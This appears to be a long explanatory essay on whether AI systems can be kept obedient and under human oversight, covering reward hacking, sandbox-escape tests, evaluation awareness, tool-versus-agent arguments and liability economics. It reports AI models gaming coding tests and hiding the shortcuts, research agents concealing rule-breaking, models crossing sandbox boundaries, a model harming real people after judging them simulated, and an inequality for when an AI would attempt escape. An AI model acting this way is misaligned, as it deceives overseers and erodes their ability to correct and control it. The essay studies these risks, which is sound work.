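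Obedience is a more forgiving target than independent goals. Software that recognises cats in photographs can be reliable enough to use without matching human judgment on every odd picture. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks an AI with quite strange motives could still be safe, provided it rejected the dangerous options it actually encountered. An instruction also usually covers a limited job, and the person who gave it can change it after seeing the result.

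Carlsmith gives a reason to think the target is achievable. Natural selection could not make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, so developers can build on concepts the models already have. A model that knows what honesty means may still be dishonest, but it is probably easier to train to be honest.

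### Training and the published rules

To teach a language model to follow instructions through reinforcement learning, developers need a way to score its responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same instruction and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives every response a score. If one response scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The language model then learns to produce responses that score higher.

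AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with the company's own rules first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. It also tells the model not to adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or gathering resources.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to do what it considers seriously wrong, but it should not deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. It should also behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

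Neither company wants a model that obeys everyone. This is compatible with human control, because a developer can retrain a model that refuses too often. A model that carried out every order except an order to stop would be far more dangerous. Accepting correction therefore matters more to human control than obedience does. The rules describe the companies' aims, but training may produce something else.

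### When the score differs from the request

Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, which may differ from what anyone asked for. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task 100 times. It solves the problem in five attempts, and in 15 others it writes a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. All 20 programs pass, so three-quarters of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training makes cheating more likely. Now suppose a reviewer catches the ten crudest cheats and gives them no reward. Five real solutions and five well-hidden cheats remain, so half of the reward goes to cheating that the reviewer can't see.

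Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes cheated on coding tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly or changed the tests to fit its code. Some users found that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the hiding as a sign that the model had some idea the user wanted something else. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for cheating. The supplement argues that available training methods reward models for any cheating they can get away with, so developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them.

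The example counts against the claim that machines have only the purposes people give them, at least if a purpose is something a person intends. It also counts against Pinker's hope that an AI clever enough to understand a request would carry it out. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the broader pattern "genie behavior", in which an AI fulfills a request by unexpected and sometimes harmful means.

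A model that fakes a test result to finish a job is still far from being an independent agent. The cheating serves the task and usually ends when the task does. Carlsmith says that most bad behaviour in current models has been of this understandable kind, in pursuit of the task or of some value the developers taught. He also accuses pessimists of counting a model's misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence while ignoring the many unfamiliar situations in which models behave well.

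### Long tasks and persistence

Soares thinks that longer tasks will change this. Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference wants it to cope when the venue cancels, a speaker falls ill and the budget shrinks. An agent that switched goals after each setback would be useless, so successful agents will be those that keep pursuing the same goal. Soares calls this "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, without claiming that the system feels anything.

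He adds that the AI's goal may not be the one its developers intended. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for food, sex and company, and once they invented contraception they could enjoy sex without having children. Training could likewise produce an AI that pursues something that was only correlated with a high score. By the time its developers noticed, the AI would be good at getting round obstacles, and it would treat their attempt to switch it off as another one.

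The link between long tasks and persistence is hard to deny, because persistence is a large part of what people want from an AI that does long tasks. It is less clear that a persistent AI must also resist the person who set the task. A good conference organiser finds another venue when the first one cancels, but stops when the client cancels the conference, because the job was to do what the client wanted. Soares can reply that the AI has to learn this exception in training and still apply it correctly in situations nobody tested.

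### Safe agents without long-term goals

Carlsmith argues that safe AI need not have long-term goals of its own. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, require a system to pursue only the immediate task. The benefits of seizing power take time to arrive, so a system without long-term goals gains little from it.

He also separates caring about results from caring about actions. A person who refuses to lie does not try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and might refuse to tell one lie now even if that meant telling five later. Similarly, an obedient AI would choose actions according to whether they follow its instructions. If told to shut down, it would do so, even though it could then follow no more instructions. An AI that tried to maximise its total obedience over time would have a reason to refuse.

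Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to work towards results over several years. These systems will have some reason to seek power, so their safety depends on what holds them back. His account can be put as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to escape control succeeds, *G* what the AI would gain by it, *L* what it would lose if it failed, and *I* its aversion to the act itself. The AI makes the attempt only if

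*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *I*.

With *G* = 10, *L* = 40 and *I* = 2, an AI with a 50% chance of success doesn't make the attempt, because 0.5 × 10 = 5 is less than 0.5 × 40 + 2 = 22. At a 95% chance it does, because 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 is more than 0.05 × 40 + 2 = 4. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that *p*, the chance of success, is close to 1, which makes failure almost irrelevant. Developers can keep *p* low for less capable AI by limiting what the system can reach. As AI gets more capable, preventing an attempt depends more on *I*.

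That aversion has to cover the right things. An AI told to make money and never to lie might find a way to cheat people without saying anything false. Each new prohibition rules out one method, and a strong planner looks for the closest one still allowed. Carlsmith regards this as a real problem and says relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power would be extremely dangerous. His reply works best for the next few generations of AI, which he hopes will help researchers make later ones safe.

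### Ten failures that training reduced

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that developers can correct AI. The researchers asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted ten behaviours, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking.

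For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, had about 30 minutes on one chip to apply it, and received a score based on three to five tests. Each test was scored on a scale from 0%, for no improvement over the original model, to 100%, for a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 0% on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

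For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In further runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

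These results support Pope and Belrose. Developers can retrain a network against many kinds of misbehaviour, quickly and cheaply, and the improvement extends to situations outside the training. However, researchers already knew how to measure all of these failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is vaguer and harder for people to check, so AI agents doing this work could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. Even in this well-measured setting, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed that they had broken a rule.

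### Obeying limits when cheating would pay

Anthropic tested whether its models respect limits when breaking them is the easiest way to succeed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The models could solve most tasks only by escaping the sandbox, and the test counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it.

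| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In 1,800 scenarios, 39% would be about 700 violations and 3.1% would be about 56. This was a demanding test of obedience because a model that stayed within its limits usually had to fail the task. Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model, so greater ability did not bring more rule-breaking here. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that more effective AIs inevitably become less willing to accept limits. It fits Carlsmith's view that a system can pursue a task hard and still refuse certain ways of completing it.

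A less controlled example supports the same conclusion. CBS News reports that during an exercise, one Anthropic model was told it had no internet access, detected that it was on the open internet, and stopped on its own. Other models in the incidents disclosed last summer, including those in the July attack on Hugging Face, did not stop.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Good test results are less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tested an early version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

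If a model usually suspects it is being tested, its overall rate of rule-breaking doesn't show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and breaks the rules in 31, an overall rate of 3.1%. If all 31 violations were among the 960, the model never misbehaved when it thought the situation was real. If they were all among the other 40, it misbehaved in 78% of those. Even if there were no violations at all, only 40 results would come from a model that suspected nothing. That would be enough to rule out a failure rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, whereas 1,000 such results could rule out one above 0.3%. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from two different tests, so this example can't be used to estimate the true rate for Mythos 5.2.

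A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. Cheema reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, 36% of Opus 5.5's and 35% of Mythos 5.1's. Cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

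Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate of test awareness, yet Mythos 5.1 crossed the sandbox boundary about six times as often. Awareness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the audits and the sandbox were separate tests, and a model might act on a suspicion that it is being tested more in one than in the other.

A model's suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied a security incident in which the older Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK AISI test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently went ahead even in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The investigators found similar results in models from other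 companies. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

Developers can therefore learn less from good test results, though bad ones remain informative. They can partly compensate by watching models in actual use, and Anthropic draws on internal transcripts and outside testing as well as its own evaluations. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

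Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but he worries that the company assesses each model by how it differs from the one before. A series of small changes could each look acceptable but together undermine the original case for safety.

### Obedient AI beside uncontrolled AI

Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is not to build one. Byrnes doubts that everyone will take this advice. He says he would be pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it.

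He gives several reasons. Someone who badly wants a result, such as a cheaper solar cell or victory in a war, may decide the best way to get it is to build an AI that wants it just as badly. Others may come to think it wrong to create minds that exist only to serve. Some will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, and some will remove the limits just to see what happens. A few even welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity.

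Byrnes therefore expects a future with both closely supervised AIs and uncontrolled ones that seek power. The outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He leans towards pessimism and says that reasonable people can disagree, but he considers 1% an unreasonably low estimate of the chance of a catastrophic takeover.

Pope and Belrose's argument still matters in such a world. If obedient AI is cheap and reliable, most people will probably use it, and they will have more AI for defence than a few reckless builders have for attack. This advantage would shrink if large companies and governments also wanted AI that works without supervision. Most of Byrnes's reasons apply to small numbers of people, but many people badly want results, and the organisations that want them most badly often have the money to build the most capable systems.

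## The objection that autonomy is too valuable to leave out

An obedient AI is often worth less to its owner if it has to wait for approval before acting. The independent writer Gwern Branwen based his reply to Holden Karnofsky on this difference. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will choose agents over tools because agents deliver results rather than just advice, and that agents will be more intelligent because a system that can choose what to study and what to try will learn more. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for these pressures, and the argument doesn't assume that an AI resents or disobeys its owner.

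### Results and advice

The economic half of the essay runs roughly as follows:

1. People want things done, and they want advice mainly as a means to that.
2. With a tool, a person still has to approve or carry out each step, which costs time and money and adds mistakes.
3. As AI gets faster, cheaper and more accurate, the human step makes up more of the remaining delay, cost and error.
4. So users gain more and more by removing that step, and those who remove it outcompete those who keep it.

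In one of Branwen's examples, an investor has little use for excellent advice about a share that will be a good buy only for the next few microseconds. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, makes a similar point about driverless taxis. Hardly anyone would use one if riders had to specify every action, and there is no time to consult a person when a car is about to crash. According to the paper, this autonomy also reduces human control.

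Branwen's best commercial example is YouTube. The site used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which also accounted for how each recommendation affected what the viewer did later. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos. Each recommendation still looked like a tool's output, because viewers decided what to click, but the system was now rewarded for changing what people did.

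Branwen tries to say the same of Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool. He suggests that it has become a "secret agent" because Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. This is less convincing, because people at Google decide which changes to keep and a driver can still ignore the route.

The first premise is also too broad. A patient deciding whether to have risky surgery may want good advice and the final say, and would not be better off if a machine booked the operation. The argument applies mainly to work that people would gladly hand to someone else, though that is a large part of the economy.

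### When review takes most of the time

Branwen's claim about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes a share *h* of the time a job needs, removing all the other delay speeds the job up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, while its rivals compete over microseconds.

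Keeping people out of the way also creates risks. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen was not too surprised, reasoning that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions, and that without them it is hard to identify a fault in time.

Two invented cases show how much the value of dropping review can vary.

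| | Coding task | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the work itself | 5 minutes | 300 days |
| Time for human review | 55 minutes | 30 days |
| Review's share of the total, *h* | 92% | 9% |
| Most that faster work can gain if review stays, 1/*h* | 1.09 times | 11 times |
| Gain from dropping review | 12 times | 1.1 times |

The coding task takes an hour with review and five minutes without it. Making the AI even faster would save almost no time while the reviewer stays. The factory takes 330 days with review and would still take 300 without it.

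Review used to take a smaller share of programming time. If a person had needed 300 minutes to write the same code, review would have taken 15% of the total, and dropping it would have made the job only 1.18 times faster. Review now causes most of the delay because AI has made everything else so quick. This is the best part of Branwen's argument, because it implies that the temptation to remove people will grow as AI improves, even if nobody's attitude to risk changes.

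But the formula measures only the delay on a single job. A company with thousands of jobs can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, so review adds to its wage bill without reducing its output. The formula also leaves out the time saved by catching faults. Suppose one coding task in ten contains a fault that takes 600 minutes to repair if nobody catches it. Skipping review then adds an average of 60 minutes of repairs to each task, which is more than the 55 minutes it saves.

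Branwen expects that defence to weaken as well, because people will eventually add more mistakes than they catch. He points to "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and people picked among them. By around 2007, he writes, human errors increasingly decided games, including slips of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

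Chess suits his argument unusually well because it has complete rules and an undisputed winner within hours, so players could see exactly when they had become a liability. A company that lets an AI choose its strategy doesn't get such a clear result.

### Acting in order to learn

Branwen considers the half of his argument about intelligence more important. He claims that the ability to choose actions makes a system better even at answering questions.

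Suppose engineers want to find the temperature, between 1 and 1,000 degrees, at which a part fails. If they must choose all their tests in advance, they need to test nearly every degree to be sure. If they can choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Branwen finds similar gains at many levels of an AI system. A network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, or compute for longer on hard questions. A network trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns more if it can select more cat photographs. Software can also search for better network designs than people would think of.

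The gains from autonomy can be largest when a system acts on its surroundings. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain one successful grip, so a network trained only on that collection might never learn to pick anything up. A robot that tries its best guess and improves on the result can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

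He admits that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models support his point, since most of their general knowledge comes from predicting text rather than from reinforcement learning.

This half of the objection is weak because it uses "action" for very different things. When a network gives more weight to one word in a sentence, it changes nothing outside the computer, and no supporter of tool AI has asked to approve that choice. People want to approve actions such as spending money, contacting strangers or running an experiment on patients. A laboratory can let its AI choose which of a million molecules to simulate next, then require a chemist's signature before anyone makes one. This arrangement would keep most of the benefit of adaptive search and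 add a short delay at the end.

AlphaGo learned in simulated games, too. Its history is good evidence that acting helps in training, but not that a trained system must act without approval. Branwen's argument is much stronger where no good simulation exists and the AI can learn only from real customers, patients or machines, because every approval then slows the learning as well as the work.

### The proof that an agent can match a tool

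Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it can do equally well when other actions don't help and better when they do.

Let *T* be the set of ways a tool could behave, *A* the larger set of ways an agent could behave, and *V*(*x*) the score for behaviour *x*. Because *A* contains everything in *T*, the highest score in *A* is at least as high as the highest score in *T*. This is certainly true, but what it implies for real systems depends on several assumptions.

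Branwen states two of the proof's assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it must be able to plan far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. The proof also assumes that having the extra options has no downside, though training an agent to use them well may take effort that could have gone into a better tool. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a company must choose between the agent and the tool it has managed to build. Finally, it assumes that *V* counts everything that matters.

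Suppose a tool helps its user finish 90 tasks out of 100. An agent finishes 95 by itself, but on one of the other five it deletes a database worth as much as 20 tasks. The agent scores higher than the tool, 95 to 90, if we count only finished tasks, but lower, 75 to 90, if we also subtract the damage. The proof is about a perfect agent, which would not have deleted the database.

The same reasoning can also support keeping people involved. An agent that can consult a person can do anything an agent without that option can do, because it can choose never to ask. So the best agent with someone to consult is at least as good as the best agent without. But the agent still decides when to ask, so people don't control it. A human veto takes options away from the agent, and according to the proof it can lower the best possible score but not raise it. People want a veto because they don't fully trust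 the score, or the agent's ability to maximise it safely.

### Pressure from competitors

Owners who distrust their AI might keep a veto even if it costs them money. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that competition may not let them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, but are far more worried than he is. Their argument, which *Science* published in May 2024, has four steps:

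1. AI that acts by itself will become faster and cheaper than human workers.
2. Checking its decisions will remain slow and expensive, because people do the checking.
3. Companies, governments and armies that cut back on checking will therefore gain an advantage over those that don't.
4. The others may have to follow or lose, so AI could take over critical roles without most organisations wanting that result.

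They write that AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". The argument therefore doesn't depend on most of the dispute about obedience. Even if each system did roughly what its owner asked, people could still end up depending on thousands of decisions nobody had checked.

Software companies provide an early test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief ordered engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many proposed code changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

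| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still looked at about two-thirds of the changes, but they increasingly approved them without comment. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through on an AI's approval alone. Bengio and colleagues predicted this drift, although here it came from an internal target and not directly from a rival.

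The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the company lost little by checking less, at least at first. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which makes a free operating system, and from the security group OWASP require human review of every change. Low stakes probably don't explain StrongDM's choice, because it sells software that controls access to other companies' systems.

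Using AI as a reviewer has not clearly removed the bottleneck either. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. But 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. So some of what looks like a loss of control may be people moving from small decisions to bigger ones, as pilots did when autopilots took over the steering.

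### Work that moves at physical speed

Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI article on controlling agents is partly a reply to Bengio and Hinton. He says that most important decisions go through a proposal, a review and then the work itself, which nearly always happens at the speed of the physical world. The invented figures above show why his example of a factory blueprint supports his argument, since the company would give up its last chance to catch a design mistake in order to open 30 days sooner.

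Lee also points out that many organisations could already be far more productive if they cut back on oversight, but choose not to. In finance, health care, pharmaceuticals, aviation and car manufacturing, he thinks the gain from speed is small compared with the damage a serious mistake does to a company's reputation and its standing with regulators. A video game start-up may skip formal code review, while a hospital system tests an update for months. If competition inevitably eliminated slow checks, it should have eliminated many of them before AI arrived.

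This is a good answer for hospitals and factories, but past restraint is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because removing a review rarely made anything 12 times faster when people did all the work. Lee's experience with the coding agent Claude Code also fits Branwen's argument. It kept asking him to approve commands he often didn't understand, and he got so tired of this that he gave it blanket permission for many of them. He relied instead on limits to what the agent could access, one of several alternatives to approving every step.

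### Whether unsafe AI loses money

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against the competition argument in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They view AI as a "normal technology" that people can control without drastic new policies, much as they control electricity or the internet.

They accept much of Branwen's argument. If a person must approve every action, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the reviewer either approves actions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they think this rules out only an extreme form of control, and that companies will still pay for audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

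Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. They believe that safety contributed to these results, with some help from regulators who could revoke a licence. Regulators still have power over the industry, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction, according to Fortune.

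But every company in that comparison was trying to remove the driver. The example suggests that markets can reward safe autonomy, but it gives no reason to expect markets to keep people in the loop.

Markets don't always reward safety either, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation companies all competed by neglecting it. They could do so because workers and customers suffered most of the harm, and few people could judge how safe a factory or a steamboat was before something went wrong. The essay says these races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of that harm, but that this has not happened with social media. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, while researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms do, which is much harder to trace than the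 cause of a car crash.

They also expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because good test results often fail to carry over to real use. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on the doctor's own conclusion. This failure gives hospitals a reason to be careful, but they were using the tool before people discovered how bad it was.

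The essay's case rests partly on its prediction that AI will rarely do much better than people using AI. The essay named political forecasting as a skill in which trained people would keep up, but that has become less certain. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie. The prediction could still hold, but if the trend continues, companies will have less reason to pay for a human opinion.

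### Who pays for the damage

Both sides can be right about different industries. Let *G* be what a firm gains by letting an AI act without approval, *p* the extra chance of a disaster that this creates, *L* the damage a disaster would do, and *s* the share of that damage the firm would have to pay. A firm that cares only about money grants the autonomy if

*G* > *s* × *p* × *L*.

Society benefits only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, because others bear whatever damage the firm doesn't.

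Suppose a plan would earn a firm $1 million but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $5 billion in damage, of which the firm would pay 10%. The expected damage is $5 million, and the firm's share of that is $500,000. The firm goes ahead because it expects a net gain of $500,000, even though the expected net loss to society is $4 million. It would change its mind only if it had to pay more than 20% of the damage.

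Competition can raise *G*. Suppose another firm would have to pay 40%, or $2 million on average. It keeps human approval because dropping it would gain only $1 million. Then its rivals drop approval, and it stands to lose $3 million of business by being slower. Dropping approval is now worth $4 million, so it follows them. Bengio and colleagues describe this race. A rule that required every firm to keep approval would remove the extra $3 million, which is only business moving from one firm to another. Bengio and colleagues also want to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, so on this point their view is closer to that of the two computer scientists than the two groups' forecasts suggest.

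Raising *s* is difficult. If the firm in the first example has only $500 million, it can pay at most 10% of $5 billion, whatever the law requires. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. An article in Lawfare names this as one of three reasons why leading AI companies invest too little in safety, along with slow regulation and the race among companies. It proposes that the companies share liability for catastrophic damage that no single company could pay for, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other.

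In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging firms earlier, by having courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. A 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that cost the firm $100 million would add $1 million to its expected bill. That would bring the total to $1.5 million, and dropping approval would no longer pay. But this works only if near misses come before the catastrophe. Weil concedes on the Institute for Law & AI blog that some catastrophes may give no such warning, and that courts could not fairly charge the first company in a race for the harm its rivals do later.

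Insurance might help, since an insurer would charge more for risky systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests requiring insurance for AI above a certain level of autonomy. The paper warns that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, and that nobody can set a price for the insurance without standard incident reports and records of what each system did.

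Their economic model also explains why firms may not know *p*. The cost of checking a piece of work rises with the checker's wage and with the time mistakes take to show, and falls with the checker's experience. AI keeps reducing the cost of doing the work but does much less to make mistakes show sooner, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues add that firms which stop hiring beginners will later run short of experienced checkers.

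Even full liability would not restrain a firm that badly underestimates the danger. If the firm in the example were fully liable but believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, it would expect to pay only $500,000 and would drop approval. Knight Capital let faulty software trade even though its own money was at risk.

### Which industries fit which case

| Field | Gain from removing human approval | Who pays for a serious mistake | Likely result |
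|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, medicines, factories | Usually small, because testing or building takes longer than review | Largely the company | People keep approving the main decisions |
| Driverless taxis | Very large, because the service depends on it | Largely the company, since crashes are easy to trace | Autonomy, introduced carefully |
| Ordinary business software | Large | The company for obvious faults, customers for hidden ones | Human review becomes thinner |
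| High-speed trading | Very large | The firm for its own losses, other investors for a market crash | Autonomy with automatic limits |
| Social media feeds | Large | Mostly users and the public | Autonomy with weak safeguards |
| The most advanced general AI | Very large | The public, once damage exceeds the developer's wealth | Too much autonomy unless the law changes |

Stock trading shows that people can manage the risks of fast automated systems without slowing everything down. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, rather than asking people to approve each trade.

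An industry's incentive to speed up review can also change. Drug companies have little reason to rush reviews while clinical trials take years, but they would have more if reliable simulations replaced some of those trials. Lee's argument supports human review only where the physical work stays slow.

The condition holds least well in war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, where accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them and which, unlike nuclear weapons, led to no arms race. An army pays no damages to the enemy it defeats, and if it would lose the war without a faster weapon, it may value that weapon as highly as avoiding defeat. It does suffer when a weapon kills its own troops, which gives commanders some reason to keep control, but much less once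 jamming cuts their drones off from the operators.

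## How much autonomy AI systems have been given so far

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 that people should expect powerful AI to be a tool by default. Gwern Branwen replied that people would build agents, because agents are worth more. Companies have since built and sold enough AI that both forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### Scoring the 2012 prediction

A 2023 online forum post attempted this comparison. Its author credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But the author thought Branwen was winning, because developers were already turning such models into agents as fast as they could.

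One forum user replied that year that the debate was a draw because both sides had been fairly wrong. In this user's view, a single model could do many more kinds of work than supporters of tool AI had expected, but it hardly acted on its own. Another user still expected agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither take a long series of actions without people nor learn as they went, even though nobody had agreed to hold them back.

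Those five years run until 2028, but agents already take long series of actions on their own, so the evidence no longer looks evenly balanced. Karnofsky was right that general AI could be very useful before it acted for itself, but his prediction about what companies would go on to build has failed in programming, where agents are now a standard product.

His claim that developers can separate planning from acting has held up better. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can turn this requirement off.

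### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives AI models software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

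Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings. These took 35 months, or a little under five months each, which is faster than the original trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's own estimate of one doubling every 129 days since 2023.

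A twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely leave the model alone for twelve hours. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the model may finish much faster than a person would. It also allows the model to fail half the time. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time *t* that a task takes a person. In a simple version of that curve, a model with time horizon *h* succeeds with probability

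1/(1 + *t*/*h*).

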